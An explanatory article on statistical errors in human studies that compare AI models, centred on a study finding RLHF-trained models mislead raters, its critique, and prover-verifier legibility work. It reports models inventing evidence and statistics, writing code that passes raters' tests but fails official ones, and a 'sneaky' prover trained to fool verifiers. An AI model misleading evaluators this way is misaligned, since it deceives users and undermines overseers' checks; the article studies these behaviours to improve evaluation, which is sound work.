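# Statistical errors in human studies that compare AI models

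## What does a human study of AI models measure?

A human study of AI models is an experiment in which people judge what the models produce. Developers and researchers run such studies to support claims that one chatbot gives better answers than another, that a new model argues more persuasively than an old one, or that a certain kind of training makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. They turn people's judgments into percentages or average scores, then check whether the difference between the models is larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

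Psychologists and medical researchers have long run experiments like these, and know a good deal about how they go wrong. But researchers who test language models have largely ignored what other sciences have written about analysing experiments, as Miller (2024) observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

### The parts of a study

The simplest study has two models, A and B, and a set of questions. A question is one task for the models, such as a reading question about a short story or a programming problem. An output is one model's response to one question. Raters, the people in the study, read the outputs and judge them. They may be crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, or specialists such as doctors and programmers. For some questions the researchers also have a gold label, which is the answer or verdict they treat as the truth. It may come from an answer key, which can contain mistakes,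 or from running a program against a set of tests.

Raters in these studies usually do one of three tasks. The first is to score a single output, often from 1 to 5. This is quick, but people use scales differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three raters scored the same outputs, and their averages were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. The second task is to choose the better of two outputs shown side by side. This avoids the scale problem and gives a win rate (B wins 60% of the time, say), but it doesn't show whether both outputs were good or both bad. The third task is to decide whether an output is correct, often within a few minutes. The researchers then check the decision against the gold label.

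The study can detect that a rater is wrong only in the correctness task, because a preference has no correct answer to check it against. The time limit is also part of what the correctness task measures, because a rater with three minutes will catch different mistakes from one with an entire afternoon.

### The estimand

Suppose ten raters judge 100 wrong outputs from each of two models, A and B, and accept 30% of A's and 40% of B's as correct. The researchers report that model B is more convincing. The arithmetic is correct, but it is not yet clear what quantity the ten-point difference estimates.

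A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate, including the people, questions and models that quantity refers to. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study must define its estimand in terms that exist outside any statistical model. The claim "Model B is more convincing" doesn't meet this requirement because it doesn't specify the people, the questions or the models being compared.

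A study's result may describe only the raters who took part, or also people like them who didn't. This distinction can change the conclusions. Sadab and Sakhawat compared eight models, or 28 pairs, using 6,960 judgments from three raters. When they treated those raters as the only people of interest, 19 pairs differed by more than chance would explain. When they analyzed the same judgments but treated the raters as a sample from a wider population, no pairs did. Dropping one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three possible cases.

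The claim may also refer either to these 100 questions or to all questions of their kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates the two for automatic tests. It calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across all similar questions "generalized accuracy". The wider claim is more uncertain because the questions are now a sample as well. According to NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of that work, two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one. A study that makes the wider claim must also sample its questions fairly from the wider set, or correct an uneven sample with sampling weights, which make over-sampled and under-sampled questions count in their true proportion.

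Finally, "model B" may mean one particular copy of a model, or the method that trained it. Training starts from random values and presents examples in a random order, so running the same method twice gives two different models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished between an artifact and the procedure behind it, and released 25 copies of the early language model BERT that differed only in these random choices. The resulting differences can be large. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs of one training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the direction of the effect depended on the run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that the variation from rerunning a training method is roughly twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report.

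These results come from automatic tests, where an extra copy requires only computing time, but in a human study every extra copy needs its own judgments. This matters most for claims about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. A study that compares one model before and after RLHF supports a claim about those two versions, but it is not enough to show that RLHF makes models more convincing in general.

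Three choices with two options each give eight possible claims, and the same five-word sentence can express any of them. No single claim is right for every study. A company that must choose between two finished products, for example, may care only about this particular copy of each. The narrower claims are also easier to establish, which is a good reason to make them as long as the researchers say which claim they are making. Treating a panel as fixed makes reliability figures look better. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models as raters, sensibly accepts those figures only for the narrower claim and recommends that a report state which claim it makes.

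### Bias and chance

A study's estimate can differ from the estimand because of bias or sampling error. Bias is error that repeating the study does not remove. Suppose raters at large would accept 40% of B's wrong outputs, but the study recruits only careful readers, who accept 30%. The bias is −10 percentage points whether the study recruits ten of them or ten thousand. Sampling error comes from chance differences between samples, so two equally sound studies of the same quantity might find 36% and 43%.

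A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not reduce bias. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that favours long answers. If the judge's scores are the only evidence, judging more examples "only refines the biased estimate". Bias can also arise without a faulty judge. In another of the paper's examples, a system sends harder requests to a larger model, which makes that model look worse than it is.

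The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For a share p among n independent judgments, it is √(p(1−p)/n), so a share of 40% among 100 judgments has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many judgments, because n is under the square root.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 30% to 50%. If the study has no bias and the researchers repeated it many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

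The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models did not really differ. With 30% for A and 40% for B, each on a separate set of 100 outputs, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points and p is about 0.14. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. A p-value of 0.14 does not mean there is a 14% chance that the models are equal. A very small p-value does not rule out bias, because a study with enough of the careful readers described above would give a precise but wrong estimate.

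That calculation is an unpaired comparison, which treats the two groups of judgments as unrelated. A paired comparison uses the differences within matched units. Suppose both models answered the same 100 questions wrongly, and raters accepted both outputs on 25 questions, only B's on 15, only A's on 5 and neither on 55. Raters still accepted 30% of A's outputs and 40% of B's. But they judged both outputs the same way on 80 of the questions, so the effects of how easy or hard those questions were to judge cancel out. The standard error of the difference falls to 4.4 points and p falls to about 0.02, which makes the ten-point difference significant.

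Researchers can match by rater instead of by question, and the choice depends on the estimand. All these formulas also assume that the units are independent, which they often aren't. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled when he accounted for many questions sharing a passage. Ten judgments from one rater may also not be independent, because that rater's habits affect all ten.

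### Accepting and rejecting, right and wrong

When raters judge correctness, every judgment falls into one of four cells. Here are 100 judgments of outputs from a model that is right 60% of the time.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Rater rejects | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Dividing each cell by its column total gives the four rates. Raters accept 48 of the 60 right outputs, a true positive rate (sensitivity) of 80%, and reject the other 12, a false negative rate of 20%. They accept 16 of the 40 wrong outputs, a false positive rate of 40%, and reject the other 24, a true negative rate (specificity) of 60%. The two errors have different names in research on how people use AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting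 correct advice.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The raters accepted 64 outputs, and 16 of those were wrong, so that share is 25%. This is the chance that an output is false given that a user believed it, and it changes with the model's accuracy even when the raters do not change. If the model were right 90 times in 100 and the raters kept the same habits, they would accept 72 right outputs and 4 wrong ones. The false positive rate would still be 40%, but only about 5% of the accepted outputs would be wrong.

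A false positive rate is also ambiguous on its own. A rater who accepts every output has a rate of 100%, however convincing the model is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with two versions of an advice system. From one version to the other, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People followed both kinds of advice more often and were no better at telling good advice from bad. So when a study reports how often raters accepted wrong outputs, readers also need to know how often they accepted correct ones.

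The table also applies to studies that never mention correctness. Suppose models A and B are both right 60% of the time, and raters accept 80% of the right outputs from each. If raters accept 40% of A's wrong outputs and 60% of B's, they will approve 64 of A's 100 outputs and 72 of B's. Anyone who uses approval to measure quality will conclude that B is eight percentage points better, but the whole difference comes from raters accepting more of B's wrong outputs.

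### Why people still do the judging

Language models can now do the rating themselves. These automatic judges are fast and cheap, and they have become a standard tool for assessing models. Kim (2026) writes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers usually check how well the judge agrees with experts on a few conveniently chosen cases, then stop using the experts.

For some claims, an automatic judge cannot replace human raters even in principle. If the estimand is how often people accept model B's wrong outputs, the judge's verdict can at best predict it. Kim's alternative keeps human ratings as the target and uses the judge to reduce how many are needed. The judge scores every output, people score a random sample of them, and the analysis combines the two sets of scores. If the judge's scores account for 70% of the variance in human ratings, 65 human ratings plus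 2,000 automatic ones give as precise an estimate as 200 human ratings alone. Reaching that precision takes at least 60 human ratings, however many automatic ones are added.

When a claim is about correctness, people are needed to measure the judge's errors, since a judge has the same four rates as a rater. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the raw score can differ from the true accuracy. A judge with the rates in the table would score a model that is right 60% of the time at 64%, and one that is right 90% of the time at 76%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 12. The raw score can be corrected by subtracting the false positive rate and then dividing by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the first model, this gives (64 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 60%. But people must label outputs to estimate these two rates. Lee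 and colleagues show that with enough of those labels and a good enough judge, the corrected score can be more precise than human evaluation alone.

The LLM judge's error rates may also differ from one model to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used error rates from one model to correct the scores of two. In one test, the result seemed conclusive but ranked the less accurate model higher. The remedy is to collect more human labels for each model separately.

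Lee and colleagues assume that human disagreement is absent or already resolved, which seems to be the weakest point of their approach. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored 1,600 news summaries with a single automatic judge. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. Each panel was internally consistent, so neither was merely guessing. The panels also worked differently, since the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. The data don't show which panel was right. A claim that a judge agrees with humans therefore needs an estimand, as does a claim that one model is more convincing than another.

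Using an automatic judge therefore does not avoid the problems of a badly run human study. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that if people answer questions on which they have no settled view, a judge's high agreement with their answers is meaningless, and every later use of the judge spreads the fault.

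## How did two well-known studies test whether people can spot a model's mistakes?

In 2024 two groups of researchers had people check the work of language models under time limits. One group tested whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder to notice, and concluded that it does. The other tried to train a model whose mistakes would be easier to notice, and reported some success. Both studies used the correctness task with gold labels. Developers have since replaced the models with much stronger ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the problems with the designs don't depend on which models the raters judge.

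### Does training on approval mislead people?

Most RLHF uses a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a language model's answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) warned that if people tend to accept mistakes that come with a good argument, the reward model will predict high ratings for those mistakes. The language model can then raise its score by making its mistakes more convincing instead of rarer. They called this effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

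Wen and colleagues tested the idea on reading questions and programming problems. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people with no time limit had decided the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues cut the four answer options down to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

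Wen and colleagues made their starting models by training Llama-2-7B, for reading, and Deepseek-Coder-7B, for programs, to imitate human-written examples. Both models were small even for 2024. The researchers then trained the reading model further in two separate ways. One used a task-specific reward model, trained to imitate people's verdicts on exactly this kind of answer and argument. The other used a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

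The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward was meant to approximate the judgment of raters, who in a trial had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. It was a reasonable substitute, since its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters.

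### How the raters worked

Wen and colleagues hired 35 raters for the reading questions through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programs, they used ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. These were the people who remained after a training round that began with 45 people for the reading questions and 20 for the programs.

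Raters on the reading task had three minutes to look at the question, the text, the two options and the model's argument, and choose the correct option. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the raters had to search the text for evidence. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program on them.

Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only answers above 50% counted as acceptance, so "unsure" (50%) counted as rejection. The pay discouraged programming raters from choosing "unsure", because it earned $2, while a verdict with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong.

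Raters judged both models' outputs on 250 questions from each dataset. Wen and colleagues drew 200 questions on which the models were both right or both wrong, balanced between the two cases, then added 50 on which only one model was right. Because this was not a simple random sample, they later corrected the overall rates with sampling weights, which works only if the weights match how they drew the sample. No rater judged the same question twice or was told which model had produced an output.

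### What happened after training

Raters approved of all three trained models more often than of the starting models, and they were also wrong more often.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | p-value for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 0.003 |
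| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 0.003 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 0.049 |

The best-known results are the increases in false positive rates, which the abstract gives as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programs. These are differences in percentage points, and in relative terms both rates rose by about 60%. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only on questions that both models answered incorrectly, so that raters faced the same questions for each model. These made up about half of the 200 matched questions, so the rates are based on about 100 questions rather than 250.

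The models did not improve much at the tasks themselves. With the general reward, correctness on the reading questions fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. These two figures and the error rate are enough to work out where the extra approval came from. Approval minus correctness equals the share of outputs that raters wrongly accepted minus the share they wrongly rejected, and this difference grew by 11.2 points. The error rate is the sum of the same two shares, and it grew by 7.4 points. So for every 100 outputs, raters wrongly accepted about nine more than before and wrongly rejected about two fewer. Correct outputs account for only 0.1 points of the rise in approval, and wrong ones account for the rest. Wen and colleagues had predicted this pattern.

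However, the reading raters did poorly from the start. Each question had two options, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. The raters were wrong 41–43% of the time on the starting models and 58.5% of the time after the task-specific training, which is worse than guessing. The programming raters started with a lower error rate of 31.3%.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters had produced the whole effect by comparing each rater's error rate on the two models. The rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of raters in the reading task with the task-specific reward, 76% in the reading task with the general reward, and 90% of those judging programs. Paired t-tests gave the p-values in the table. The p-value for programs is only just below 0.05 and comes from ten people. All three tests compare overall error rates, whereas the headline increases of 24 and 18 points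 are in the false positive rate.

Judging by the records of their work, raters do not seem to have made less effort with the trained models. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes for both models. Raters on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Raters' written comments suggest how training changed the models' answers. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model defended one option throughout and made up statistics that raters found persuasive. On the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed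 every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and the rater could easily find its error.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer or program was correct, and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the ordinary rewards. They concluded that flaws in the ordinary rewards had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses. The experiment is good evidence of this for programs but weaker evidence for reading, because the perfect reward did not depend on the argument. The resulting arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", which counts as a rejection.

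### Can training make mistakes easier to spot?

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI aimed to get models to write solutions that people could check easily, a property they called legibility. They used school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family.

Their method trains two models in turn. The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role, as its instructions specify. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier rates as convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as convincing. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on a mixture that includes the latest attempts to fool it, then train the prover against the new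 verifier. The researchers hoped that solutions a small model can check reliably would also be easy for people to check.

A comparison model trained only for correctness became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and were largely unintelligible late in training.

In the main human study, 75 raters had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and they had to guess if time ran out. They judged solutions from the starting model, from the correctness-only model at two points in its training, and from the helpful prover after each round. Kirchner and colleagues assigned solutions at random, but gave each rater a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from every version. They collected 15,983 judgments, a little over 200 per rater, and capped each person's work at four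 hours to limit the effects of practice and fatigue.

When half the solutions are right, a rater who accepts everything scores 50%, and so does a rater who rejects everything. Accuracy is then the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so it can't rise merely because raters have become more trusting or more suspicious. Wen and colleagues' false positive rates can change for either reason alone.

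Balancing correct and incorrect solutions required at least one of each for every problem. For around a third of the problems in each round, the model's 128 attempts were either all correct or all incorrect. Kirchner and colleagues dropped these problems, so their results cover only problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. They also dropped four raters whose verdicts they could not distinguish from guessing.

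As the correctness-only model trained, raters became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not solve reliably, which is where checking matters most. With the helpful prover, accuracy and speed both improved from round to round. By the end, raters checked its solutions about as well as they had checked the starting model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model. It still solved fewer than the correctness-only model, by about 60% to 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax".

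Kirchner and colleagues had also run a pilot study, which they describe as "potentially flawed". Ten raters had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have produced a trend. The pilot is the only human evidence that the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to catch as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues attach a warning to the relevant chart and explain the flaw in an appendix, but they repeat the finding in the abstract with no warning, next to the much better supported finding about the helpful prover.

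The pilot also tested a question close to Wen and colleagues'. Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being right, and likened this to the usual RLHF setup. Raters' accuracy on its solutions did not differ significantly across three rounds. The pilot was flawed and had only ten raters, so it could easily have missed a real effect and is very weak evidence against Wen and colleagues.

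### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented their paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. At the 2026 conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training behind the reading results was faulty. They had planned to build on the work and used its published code to repeat the training with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter in about 98% of their answers, whatever the question. Even the starting model that came with the code answered B 88.5% of the time.

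Chandna and colleagues traced this to the text the model received. The code cut each story after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question, and it rated the text insufficient for about 86–88% of questions. That figure is a model's estimate, but so much text was cut that the true figure is very unlikely to be small.

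The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Because the model in training could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could do little to increase the reward except make the arguments more persuasive. It is therefore unsurprising that correctness stayed at about 50% on questions with two options.

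Readers of the original paper could not easily have discovered this. An appendix table lists each model's inputs and omits the story for the reward model, but it also omits the story for the language model, which did receive a shortened version.

Chandna and colleagues then made three changes and repeated the training with the general reward. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the earlier training had left the model guessing.

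They did not repeat the human study. A model that answers 72% of the questions correctly still gets 28% wrong, and only human raters could show whether its arguments for those wrong answers are more or less convincing than before.

Their explanation also has a gap. In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that saw no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story clearly accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell during training, which by their definition means the model was no longer gaming its reward. If so, the missing text cannot be the whole reason for the original result, although they write in their summary that it was "entirely" the reason. The definition is also rather narrow, because a model could stay at chance while its arguments became more persuasive. Wen and colleagues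 reported almost this result, with correctness dropping by only 1.8 points.

There is less reason to doubt the programming result. The training code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but they object that these experiments provide little evidence of how much this happens in standard training.

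### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version that theirs was a "model organism" study, in which researchers deliberately create a model with a problem to examine it, and that flawed rewards were part of the design. They still considered the deception unintended because they had never instructed the models to deceive anyone, shown them examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They added that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

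The point about intention seems fair. A badly informed reward model can produce a result that nobody intended, and some companies probably do train models this way. The argument about imitating people is harder to accept. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had the story, though only three minutes to search it. In one of the earlier studies that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, the judges did lack the full story, but they had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

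The description of the work as a model organism study is also hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Wen and colleagues contrast their "standard, innocuous practices" with other researchers' artificial setups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape language models, treats those practices as standard. It cites the 9.4-point rise in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness as evidence of an illusion "inherent in standard RLHF pipelines".

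### A difference between models is not yet a cause

Chandna and colleagues found no fault with the human study. Their critique is compatible with every number in the table being correct, and with raters having accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting models. They dispute the words "via RLHF" in the title. Comparing two models can show that people judge them differently, but not which part of the training made the difference, because the raters saw only the outputs. Those outputs reflect everything that happened between the starting model and the trained one: the reward, the shortened stories, the missing story and the luck of one training run. More raters, fairer questions and a better statistical test would make the measured difference more trustworthy but would not clarify its cause.

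Finding the cause requires training another model that differs only in the suspected cause and having raters judge it. Wen and colleagues came closest with their perfect-reward experiment, which changed the reward but kept the human judges. Its results suggest that an imperfect reward was the cause. But the rewards in the reading task could have been imperfect because people are easily persuaded, as Wen and colleagues believe, or because the reward model had no story to check answers against. Separating these explanations would require training the same model with and without the full story and having raters judge both sets of outputs. Chandna and colleagues made this change to the story, along with two other changes, but had no raters.

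Kirchner and colleagues' results leave a similar gap, because the correctness-only solutions, on which raters did worse, were longer as well as harder to follow. With a limit of 45 seconds, the length alone could explain some of the difference. The cause of the legibility tax is also uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that they might have overestimated the tax by using the same text to solve the problem and explain the solution.

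In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) had one model solve each problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier could check. In their tests, which used much smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a model trained by a method similar to the original. So the legibility tax seems avoidable, at least on problems like these. Kim and Lee add that the original method may also have done worse because the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. The rewritten solutions look shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee ran no human study of whether people make fewer mistakes when checking them.

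## Can weights repair a sample that was not drawn at random?

Wen and colleagues chose their questions partly by whether the models had answered them correctly, as did Kirchner and colleagues. A plain average over such questions describes the mix the researchers chose, which may be very different from the mix that users encounter. Sampling weights can often correct the average if the researchers know exactly how they drew the sample, but the corrected average may still be much less precise than one would expect from the number of questions.

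### Why researchers over-sample some questions

Researchers usually depart from random sampling because the cases they want to study are rare. If a model is right 95% of the time, 200 outputs picked at random will include about ten wrong ones, which is too few to show how often raters accept mistakes. Picking 100 right and 100 wrong outputs keeps the sample the same size and gives about ten times as many mistakes to study.

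Medical researchers have the same problem with uncommon diseases. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) used records of 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein, 289 of whom had one. The researchers drew samples of 578 patients, made up of all 289 with a clot and an equal number without, to see whether these samples could replace the full group when judging a diagnostic test. This design suits human studies with automatic gold labels well, because researchers can find the wrong outputs cheaply but have to pay for every judgment.

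Researchers also over-sample to make a test harder, which can be unfair to particular models. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for classifying speakers from their words, over-sampled examples on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers had differed from the existing labels. People then relabelled these examples, and the researchers tested several models on them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers warn that its scores need to be read with this in mind. Choosing questions that one model appeared to get wrong is likely to make that model look worse than its rivals.

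### The stratified estimate

Suppose researchers divide a pool of questions into strata and sample at random within each. Let Wₕ be the share of the pool that belongs to stratum h, and ȳₕ the average result on the nₕ questions they took from it. The average over the whole pool is the sum of the stratum averages, each multiplied by its share. Random sampling makes each ȳₕ correct on average for its own stratum, so the estimate

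Σ Wₕ ȳₕ

is correct on average for the pool, however many questions came from each stratum.

Its variance, which is the square of the standard error, follows from two rules. Multiplying an average by Wₕ multiplies its variance by Wₕ², and the variances of independent samples add up. The variance of the estimate is therefore

Σ Wₕ² Sₕ² / nₕ,

where Sₕ² is the variance of the individual results within stratum h. For a yes-or-no result with a share p of yeses, Sₕ² is p(1−p). If the sample takes in a large part of a stratum, that stratum's term shrinks by a factor of 1 − nₕ/Nₕ, where Nₕ is the number of questions in the stratum. Once raters have judged every question in it, the term is zero.

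For example, a pool of 10,000 outputs might contain 9,500 right ones and 500 wrong ones. Raters judge 100 of each and accept 80 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. They accept 55% of the sample, but the estimate for the pool is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30%, or 77.5%. Weighting each output by the inverse of its chance of selection gives the same answer. A right output had a 1 in 95 chance, so it counts 95 times, and a wrong one had a 1 in 5 chance, so it counts five times.

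The 77.5% estimate has a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 2.9 points for 200 outputs picked at random from the whole pool. But the balanced sample reduces the standard error of the false positive rate from about 14 points to about 4. It is therefore better for studying mistakes and worse for estimating overall approval.

Dividing a sample into strata usually improves precision if researchers sample each stratum in proportion to its size, because no stratum can then turn up too often by chance. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on people's preferences between chatbot answers, grouping the answers by an automatic judge's score. In eight comparisons, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was 7% to 62% higher without this grouping.

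Unequal sampling can reduce the variance further when results vary more in some strata than in others. The variance is smallest when nₕ is proportional to Wₕ × Sₕ, so large, variable strata should get the most judgments. The gain may be small, though. Kim calculated that concentrating human ratings where an automatic judge predicts them poorly would reduce the number needed by up to 12.9% when the judge was excellent on one kind of output and poor on another, but by barely 2% when the gap was moderate.

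### What researchers must know

To use the formula, researchers need each stratum's true share of the pool and every question's chance of selection. For example, in Biesheuvel and colleagues' sample of equal numbers of patients with and without a clot, 271 patients with a clot and 178 without had an abnormal blood test. Without weighting, 60% of people with an abnormal test appear to have a clot. But the sample included only 289 of the 1,006 patients without a clot, so each sampled patient without one should count 3.48 times. With that weight the figure falls to 30%, the same as among all 1,295 patients. Biesheuvel and colleagues point out that researchers cannot calculate a valid figure if they do not know what fraction they sampled.

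Incorrect weights are easy to avoid in a planned study. Kim notes that the researchers set the selection probabilities themselves, so the weights are correct even if the automatic judge is not. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a working system that samples more of the content a model scores as suspicious, records each item's probability of selection, and later weights the item by the inverse of that probability. If the scores become less accurate over time, the main effect is a wider confidence interval, not a biased estimate.

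Weighting also requires every question to have had some chance of selection, because weights can't account for questions that could never have entered the sample. Kirchner and colleagues' results therefore can't be reweighted to cover the problems they dropped.

Sometimes the population of interest is the questions people ask in actual use, rather than the test set. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) weights each type of question by its share in actual use divided by its share in the test. This also assumes that the model performs equally well on a given type of question in both places. If users' geometry questions are harder than those in the test, giving geometry more weight will not fix the estimate.

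### The 250 questions in Wen and colleagues' study

Wen and colleagues weighted their results "based on our sampling procedure" to combine their 200 matched questions with the 50 on which the models differed, but they do not give each stratum's share of all questions. The calculations below, which are not from the paper, apply the formulas above to its design using assumed shares.

Suppose the models differ on half of all questions, and the other half divides equally between both right and both wrong. Each of the 50 questions must then count four times as much as each of the 200. A standard measure of what this costs is the effective sample size of the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Only the ratios between weights matter, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes, so weights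 of 1 and 4 will do:

(200 × 1 + 50 × 4)² / (200 × 1² + 50 × 4²) = 160,000 / 1,000 = 160.

The 250 questions then give about as much precision as 160 questions picked at random. If the models differed on only 20% of questions, all the weights would be equal and no precision would be lost. The split between both-right and both-wrong questions among the 200 on which the models agree can also reduce precision. With small models and hard programs, both-wrong questions might make up 60% of the total, both-right questions 10%, and questions on which the models differ 30%. The effective sample size would then be about 182.

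The even split between right and wrong outputs also needs its own correction. Suppose that in this last case the raters misjudge 20% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. The matched questions should then contribute 0.1 × 20 + 0.6 × 40, or 26 points, to the overall error rate. Weighting the 200 as if they were a random sample of all matched questions would give 0.7 × 30, or 21 points. A reader who doesn't know the shares or the number of strata can't tell whether the published error rates avoid this mistake.

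The estimated change in correctness is less certain than even the effective sample size suggests. On the 200 matched questions, the difference between the models is zero by construction, so the whole estimate comes from the other 50. If d is the share of questions on which the models differ, the standard error can be as large as d × √(1/50). For d = 30% this is 4.2 points, and one question going the other way would move the estimate by 1.2 points. For d = 50% it is 7.1 points, the same as for 100 randomly chosen questions. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 160 in that case because it assumes that results vary equally in all strata, and here they vary in only one.

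With a standard error of 4.2 points, the 95% confidence interval around the reported 1.8-point fall in correctness on the reading questions would run from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 6. The data would then be compatible with a real, moderate improvement in correctness, and any estimate of how much of the extra approval went to right outputs and how much to wrong ones would be similarly uncertain.

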